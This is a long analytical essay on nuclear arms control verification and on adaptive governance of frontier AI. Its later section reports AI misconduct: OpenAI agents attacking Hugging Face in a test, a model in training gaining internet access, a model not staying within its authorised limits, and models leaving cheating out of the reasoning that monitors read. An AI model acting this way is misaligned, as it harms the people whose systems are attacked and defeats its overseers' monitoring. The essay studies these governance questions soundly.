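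The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and neither government was ready to admit inspectors. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the United States had just developed missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. *SALT Treaties* explains that the talks began about a year late, in 1969, and that the Americans completed successful tests of these missiles during the delay. The agreement did not restrict these missiles.

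*Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, states that new missiles would roughly double the number of warheads in the Minuteman force, to about 2,100, and that the United States had no plans for more silos. The freeze therefore did not stop the United States from building anything it wanted on land. The notes acknowledge that the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more silos either.

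Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US**-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, compiled yearly counts of long-range missiles and bombers and the warheads assigned to them:

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,601 | 2,207 | 2,747 |
| 1977 | 2,092 | 10,580 | 2,562 | 4,352 |
| 1982 | 1,921 | 10,515 | 2,545 | 8,794 |
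| 1987 | 2,001 | 13,002 | 2,515 | 10,595 |

Over fifteen years the combined number of launchers rose by 3%, while the number of warheads more than doubled. American submarines had 656 missile tubes in both 1970 and 1978, but their warheads rose from 656 to 5,120. The Soviet figures are less certain because Norris and colleagues had to assume that each missile carried as many warheads as it could or as later limits allowed. The Pentagon's published counts were lower for both countries but followed the same trend.

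The treaty did not cause all of this growth, since the American programme was already under way, but it gave neither side a reason to stop. The new missiles also made a crisis more dangerous. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one and ends up worse off. If each carries ten, one missile can destroy five silos holding fifty warheads. Both sides would then have a reason to fire first, even though both had kept to the agreed number of silos.

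The two sides took more than two decades to correct their treaties' reliance on counting launchers rather than warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited multiple-warhead missiles, but the US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. START I, signed in 1991 and in force from December 1994, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but Russia abandoned it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

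### The Hotline and the standing commissions

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who arrived by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the Hotline, which opened that August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, partly to give leaders time to read and think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean were going to the aid of a US ship that Israel had attacked.

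A direct link can carry false statements, and a truthful warning still has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a large rocket rising off Norway, and officers alerted President Yeltsin, who opened the case that held his nuclear communications. The rocket was a scientific one, and Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the notice to the crews.

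SALT I also created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission handled ambiguous evidence well. When American crews put shelters over Minuteman silos during building work, the Soviet side complained that the shelters blocked the view from satellites, and the United States eventually changed the practice. When the Americans suspected that some new Soviet silos were for extra missiles, the Soviet delegates said they were for launch control, and later intelligence supported this explanation.

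The commission handled a deliberate breach badly. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty did not allow a radar of that type so far from the border. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989, after its leadership and policy had changed.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

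Soviet officials had long regarded inspection as legalized spying. In the first SALT talks, negotiators worked from American figures for Soviet forces, and a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss such details in front of Soviet civilians. The two sides first exchanged official counts of their own forces for SALT II.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the initial declarations at the bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. For thirteen years they could also return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end.

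Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine at the gate to check what was in the larger containers. A total ban made their task easier than a ceiling would have, because finding a single banned missile would prove a breach without inspectors having to count them all.

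The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, on schedule. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it, and the treaty's commission could not settle the question. The two sides no longer had an agreed way to inspect, though inspectors at the old sites might not have found the new missile anyway. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

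### Counting under New START

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, combined the earlier mechanisms. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those without missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the launcher limit was meant to stop either country from quickly expanding its deployed force. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their weapons and where they kept them, and they notified each other of movements in between. A Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with disputes.

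Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors flew in, named a base, and received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried. They then chose one missile. The base's staff opened it, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, ten such checks a year, chosen at random, would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation within a year and a 96% chance within three. If only one in a hundred did, the yearly chance would be about 10%. A small fraud might go unnoticed for a long time, but it would bring little military advantage.

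Although a heavy bomber can carry many warheads, the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, largely because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on board. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, also count the weapons stored at bomber bases, and arrive at 1,670 deployed long-range warheads for the United States and 1,796 for Russia, both above the treaty's nominal limit. The treaty did not count warheads in central storage.

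### Suspension and expiry

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although neither side had complained that the inspections themselves were failing. He demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and wanted Britain and France brought into the talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same.

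Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, and it seems to have nearly done so. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the State Department's finding that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024 but did not engage in "any large-scale activity" above it. The Federation of American Scientists says the Americans reached this judgement with their own intelligence methods, without inspectors. This favours remote monitoring, although a finding that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit is much vaguer than a count of its warheads.

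In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals since. RFE/RL reported that a US official, Thomas DiNanno, told a conference in Geneva on 6 February that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". He wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing force. China refused to join, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller.

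A week after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would stay within the treaty's limits as long as Washington did (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). But in August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Коммерсантъ, 2026) reported that the two governments were holding no talks on the subject. In October, a Kremlin spokesman called the absence of a treaty extremely dangerous and repeated that future talks must take British and French weapons into account.

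Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations. Xi also proposed a crisis communication channel among the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. This channel would extend the idea behind the Hotline to a third country. It would be easier to agree on than a limit because no country would have to give up weapons.

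Both countries can reverse New START's reductions fairly easily, because they kept many of the warheads they took off their missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates what each could add:

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400, with considerable time and effort | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | Realistically 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
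| Bombers | Up to 800, many within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

A government can keep a reserve of weapons in case its rival cheats, but the rival then has to plan for that reserve. The reversibility that protects managers of a waste repository from their own mistakes can therefore make an arms agreement less reassuring.

The same organisation proposes a new agreement that governments could verify with national or commercial satellites while on-site inspections remain politically impossible. Satellites could count silos, mobile launchers and bombers, but they would reveal much less about how many warheads each missile carries, which was the weakness of SALT I.

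### What Iraq had hidden

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits them to pursue disarmament, while the other members promise never to acquire the weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those other members do not divert uranium or plutonium from civil use. For two decades they checked almost entirely what each state had declared, and rarely looked for undeclared material or facilities.

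Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the NPT. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where scientists were doing weapons work in buildings that the inspectors did not enter. The programme came to light only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers. In June of that year, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of an inspection team that was photographing a convoy of trucks carrying parts of large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and then dropped it as inefficient, so few people outside Iraq had been looking for it.

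The IAEA began with measures it believed it already had authority to take, such as asking to visit undeclared sites. North Korea refused such a visit in 1993, after laboratory analysis had cast doubt on its account of its plutonium. In May 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq, the agency's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, relevant research, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust. A few particles can show that someone has enriched uranium there, even after the equipment is gone.

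The protocol corrects the central fault in the old system by having inspectors look for what a state has not declared. But it binds only the states that accept it. More than 140 have brought it into force, but not the ones that cause most concern. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped each time during a dispute over its nuclear programme. Members of the ozone treaty can bind a reluctant government to a faster timetable by majority vote, but the IAEA cannot impose stricter inspection that way.

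### Five-yearly reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review how it is working, which on paper resembles planned adaptation. But the conference decides by consensus, so any government can block a result. It also has no independent panel to assess whether the nuclear powers are keeping their promise to disarm, so it depends largely on what those governments report about themselves.

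Members had real leverage at the 1995 conference because the treaty's initial term was 25 years and they had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent in return for promises that included a stronger review process. Since then, a failed review has had no automatic consequence. Of the six conferences from 2000 to 2026, only those of 2000 and 2010 agreed on a substantive final document. Even when members agree, they may not follow through. In 2000 they endorsed an early start for the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is still not in force, and the preservation of the ABM Treaty, which the United States left two years later.

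The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in New York on 22 May, the third in a row to finish without a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats described the main obstacle as a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran objected, particularly because the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text to a decision.

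The draft had already shrunk from thirteen pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists deleted passages on a successor to New START, human control over nuclear weapons, and the principle that a permanent treaty does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently.

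The draft kept one useful procedural reform, which would have required the nuclear powers to discuss their national reports with the other members in person at the next conference, in 2031. On the last day the United States proposed adopting the section on reviews separately. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as an opponent. Members therefore could not agree even on how to improve the treaty's reviews.

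The treaty has been more successful than its review conferences. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty. American security guarantees to allies probably also helped limit the spread. The review conferences can have contributed little because they so rarely reach a conclusion, and the treaty's legal obligations remain in force whether or not a conference succeeds.

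### New means and new goals

In his 1987 article *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye examined what the two superpowers had learned from four decades with nuclear weapons. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government uses new information to find better means to the same goals, from complex learning, in which it changes the goals. He found that the superpowers had learned more on some subjects than on others.

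By this standard, most of the record is simple learning. The Hotline, the switch from counting launchers to counting warheads, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk and the Additional Protocol are all better means to existing goals. A government can adopt all of them and still hope to gain an advantage over its rival.

The clearest candidate for complex learning is Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union. In November 1985 he and President Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He also came to argue that his country could not make itself safe by making the United States less safe, and under the INF Treaty he gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. A sceptic can explain the treaty without assuming that his goals had changed. The Soviet economy was struggling, and the treaty removed new American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory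 within minutes.

Jeffrey Knopf, in *The Concept of Nuclear Learning* (2012), cautions against assuming that learning makes behaviour safer, because leaders can draw the wrong lesson from events. South Asia provides an example. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the next year Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir, apparently confident that its new weapons would keep India from starting a full-scale war. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases, some of which probably have nuclear roles. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Each government could conclude that it had handled the risk well and take a larger risk next time.

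Goals can also change back. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the 1985 statement almost word for word. Yet SIPRI reports that governments are relying more on nuclear weapons, and that influential people, including some leaders, now recommend them as a guarantee against attack. The methods learned over fifty years offered little protection against such a change. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, not because the inspectors had counted badly.

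### What caused the reductions

Kristensen and colleagues put the 1986 peak at about 70,300 warheads, so the present world total of 12,187 is a fall of 83%. Supporters of arms control often credit the treaties. Others credit the end of the Cold War, which left the arsenals without much of their purpose. The dates allow a rough test, at least for the United States, whose government has published its past totals:

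| Date | US military stockpile | Treaties limiting US nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| September 1967 | 31,255 | None |
| September 1989 | 22,217 | INF Treaty |
| September 1994 | 10,979 | INF Treaty |
| September 2009 | 5,113 | INF Treaty, START I and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 |
| January 2026 | About 3,700 (estimate) | New START, in its last weeks |

*Number of Nuclear Warheads*, a collection of published counts, quotes the official figures for 1967, 1989 and 2009, and the 1994 figure comes from a later official release. These figures fit the treaty explanation badly. The stockpile shrank by 9,000 warheads before the Berlin Wall fell, mostly because the armed forces retired older and short-range weapons that no treaty covered. It then halved in five years. About two-thirds of the decline from 1989 to 2009 happened before START I came into force. Kristensen and colleagues also reject the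 common official claim that recent agreements caused the reduction, since most of the worldwide reduction happened in the 1990s.

Much of the rapid reduction came from parallel announcements, with no negotiated treaty or inspections. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Gorbachev announced similar measures within days. Both had reason to worry about who would control thousands of small warheads as the Soviet Union broke up.

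The case for management is stronger on other points. The INF Treaty was signed two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and letting inspectors in may have been a cause of the rivalry's end as well as a result of its decline. START I was signed two months before Bush's announcement, after nine years of negotiation, so each side already had a detailed picture of the other's long-range forces. The lack of inspection in 1991 also left a lasting problem. Russia never let outsiders verify how many short-range warheads it had destroyed, so analysts can still only estimate that it has about 1,800 left.

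Political change therefore seems to explain most of the fall in numbers, while the treaties let each government know what forces the other had and kept long-range forces at a lower level after relations worsened. That last effect is the hardest to prove, because although Russia and the United States stayed near the New START limits through four years of war in Ukraine, both had planned their new missiles and submarines around those limits, and changing such plans takes years.

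The expiry of New START will provide better evidence of whether its ceiling limited deployments. SIPRI expects the United States and Russia to deploy more warheads in the coming years, and the world total to start rising as dismantlement slows. If deployments increase soon after the ceiling ends, while relations are no worse than in 2023, the ceiling was probably limiting them. China's expansion will complicate the comparison, because it would have given American planners a reason to want more warheads even if the treaty had survived. SIPRI puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other.

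## Frontier AI: what carries over and what does not

An arms treaty can stay useful for a decade because new missiles take years to build. Frontier AI companies release more capable models every few months, and nearly all the rules for these models date from 2023 or later. Several researchers have therefore suggested borrowing from adaptive management, so officials can update the rules as the technology changes.

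### AI as a complex system

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), two legal scholars and a mathematician, make the fullest proposal in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They treat AI as a complex system, whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from its parts. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which abilities it will gain. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao expected one set of research-level problems to remain too hard for AI for several years, but OpenAI's o3 model soon solved more than a quarter of them, up from 2% for earlier models.

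Feedback between AI models adds to the uncertainty, because text written by models ends up in the training data of later ones, and companies use some models to test others. Many products also run on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them.

Kolt and colleagues draw three principles from this. Policymakers should be able to act early and on a large scale, as with a border closure, which does the most good at the start of an epidemic, when the evidence is weakest. They should keep revising the rules as information comes in, an idea borrowed from adaptive management in environmental policy. And they should accept weaker evidence where a danger could spread quickly. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

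The case for acting on weak evidence depends on how the harm grows. Suppose that a suspected flaw, if real, doubles the number of damaged systems every month. It will have damaged 4 systems after two months and 256 after eight, so waiting those six months for better evidence would allow damage to another 252. If each month of precautions is as bad as one damaged system, acting early is worthwhile when the chance that the flaw is real is above 6 in 252, or about 2.4%. If the flaw damaged only one more system a month, acting early would not be worthwhile unless the flaw was certain to be real. Regulators often won't know which pattern they face, and Kolt and colleagues leave setting actual thresholds to later work.

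They also compare the ways in which officials can change four sets of AI rules:

| Rules | Binding | How they can change |
|---|---|---|
| US risk management framework (2023) | No | The standards agency NIST reviews it regularly, with public comment |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | A later AI law will probably replace them |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | Yes | A president can amend or revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025 |
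| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Officials can amend some provisions, standards and codes without reopening the whole law |

None of the four specifies what information would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. Experience in ecology is less encouraging, because managers without a fixed trigger could always find a reason not to change course. A legislature could keep its general standard open and still name a few results that would require the regulator to respond.

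*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes something of this kind for ministries, courts and other public bodies. Under its "if-then" rules, certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access limits, independent review or suspension. Officials would also review the arrangements and any near misses every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested the framework.

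Companies also adapt to the rules. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warns that a firm may split up or rebrand a system to keep it out of a high-risk category, so that compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention and track its effects. This is sound advice, but it requires regulators to monitor firms outside the category too.

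### Company frameworks as a learning cycle

The closest thing to an adaptive management cycle in AI is the set of safety frameworks that companies have written to govern themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Each company names capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will need if a model acquires them.

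| Part of the cycle | In a company's framework | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A capability threshold | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills |
| Monitoring | Tests of each model and records of its behaviour | Automated checks of a model's written reasoning |
| Action | Safeguards, limits on access, pauses | Training models without a live internet connection |
| Revision | A new version of the framework | Anthropic's rewrite in February |

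A threshold worked much as intended in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to meet the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework then required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the company limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

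The companies mostly leave out written predictions of what each safeguard will achieve, though Anthropic has made at least one. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former goals, includes a February plan for a better way to test the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past these safeguards, and it expected to build an internal method by January 2027 that would find at least as much as all of them together. It stated "moderate confidence" in success. Anthropic then compared the new method with bounties it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September, and on 6 October it declared the goal met, based on its own assessment.

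Monitoring is harder than in ecology because an AI model, unlike a duck in a population survey, may behave differently if something in its instructions resembles a test. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that this works less well if the model leaves its cheating out of that reasoning. Evaluators, like arms inspectors, must therefore allow for the possibility that what they see has been arranged for them.

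Revising a document also does not change the models. On 29 October, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company says its current models do not yet fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Tightening and loosening in 2026

Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the third version, released in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version weakened the commitment to pause but added public risk reports and the roadmap of goals. OpenAI has had a comparable clause since April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Both companies may have good reason to doubt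 that stopping unilaterally would help, but their triggers for action now depend on what competitors do as well as on the hazard.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an exchange about this between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin's complaints include the dropped pledge and a separate compliance framework that has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei responded by citing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model called Mythos and filtering biological requests very strictly.

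OpenAI's changes followed an accident in July, when a large group of its agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives this attack and early evidence of Astra's abilities as the reasons for stronger safeguards. The company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

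The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and eWeek also expects longer waits between releases in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This spending is encouraging, because programmes in ecology often failed when nobody would pay for monitoring. The staffing is less clear, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

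The new controls soon failed. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a change to the procedure itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The proposal is based on the safety case, which builders of waste repositories also use, though OpenAI doubts that an AI safety case can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power. By November the company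 required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews resemble the decision points that the National Research Council wanted for repositories.

OpenAI reacted much faster than the managers of nuclear weapons, who took ten years after an early warning to stop flying armed bombers. But speed was not enough, because the second incident came about a month after the company announced its first set of corrections.

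Anthropic tightened its practices in the autumn without citing an incident. One threshold in its policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a financial filing of 10 November in which the company declared this threshold met because of "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner accepts that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the expected course of research. Acting on a forecast is close to what Kolt and colleagues recommend for fast-moving dangers.

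The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models and moved the start of its next large training run from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

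### Who could check

| Change in 2026 | Direction | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser | The published policy |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Tighter | OpenAI's account, and outside reports on the attack |
| OpenAI halts its most capable models in September | Tighter | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter | The absence of a release, but not the test results |
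| Anthropic declares its research threshold met | Tighter, if action follows | The filing, and an outside report with parts removed |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Tighter, but less than it recommends | Anthropic's account |

The companies tightened more often than they loosened. But Anthropic's loosening changed a standing commitment, while most of the tightening came from decisions that a company can reverse as quickly as it made them.

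Outsiders gained more access towards the end of the year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, admitted that Anthropic had removed a lot from the published version, which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. This reason for secrecy will recur whenever the subject is the speed of research.

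In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

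All these evaluators work by invitation, whereas the American air accident board has a legal right to investigate without the airline's consent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents of lost control, and the lawsuit may let the state compel some evidence.

Amodei now wants legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. In June his company had suggested the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for an international slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that he did not think the call was genuine. The missile treaty is also a hard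 model to follow, because inspectors could look for a banned missile at a factory gate, while a slowdown in research is much harder to observe.

### A yearly review and a four-month doubling

If a capability doubles every *d* months and officials review a rule every *T* months, then between reviews the capability grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

METR measures one such capability, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR found a doubling time of about seven months over the years from 2019 to 2025, but several readings from 2026 put the recent figure at about four:

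| Time between reviews | Growth if *d* is 4 months | Growth if *d* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 years | 4,096 times | 116 times |

California requires large AI developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. That is frequent for American regulation, where the usual interval is five years. But if the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, a developer whose model can do two days' work at one review would have a model that can do more than three weeks' work by the next.

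The measure has several weaknesses. Its tasks are mostly in software and have clear answers, and it requires success in only half of attempts, which is far from reliable performance. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and in March it corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by a fifth or more. Most importantly, a model that can work eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. The figure of 4,096 shows only that nobody should expect a rule to remain unchanged through four years of steady doubling.

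OpenAI has proposed a different metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It would combine perplexity with other tests to set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and adjust them as confidence in safety grows. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

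Companies can partly avoid the calendar problem by reviewing safeguards for each new model, as they already do. Waiting periods also help, by slowing the growth in task length. If task length doubles every four months, it grows about 8% in 14 days and 41% to 67% in 60 to 90 days. A waiting period delays at most that much growth, because developers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

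### Revising the EU AI Act

The EU wrote a timetable for revision into its AI Act. Each year the European Commission must consider whether to change the list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and the list of banned practices. It must report on parts of the Act's design by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat both reports every four years.

The Commission can add a high-risk use without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. It must first weigh several factors, including how easily people could reverse the outcome. It can also change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. But no finding obliges the Commission to act, which supports Kolt and colleagues' point about missing triggers.

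*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the lessons are supposed to reach the Commission. Companies learn by trying to comply, sometimes in a regulatory sandbox, where they develop a system under a regulator's supervision. National authorities, standards bodies and the EU's AI Office then collect the results and pass them on. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty helps because it leaves room to work out what a general requirement means in practice, though they accept that it also makes firms hesitate to invest.

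The EU lacks the separation of roles found in the American cases of planned adaptation. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, both enforces the rules for general-purpose models and gathers evidence about them.

The first large revision bypassed these mechanisms. The Digital Omnibus, an ordinary amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The postponed duties had not yet applied to anyone, so there were no results to show whether they worked.

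For frontier models, much of the detail is in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices match this code and California's law, but it kept its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI promises to update the new document as its processes and the legal requirements change. A regulator reading a new version will need to know whether a change in the company's processes or in the legal requirements prompted the update.

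### Solve it once or keep managing it

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether people could survive technology. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes his answer, "For progress there is no cure." The only safeguard von Neumann could see was a long series of small, correct decisions. Nielsen thinks people have made such decisions surprisingly well so far, but fears that very capable AI would create new dangers faster than people could respond to them.

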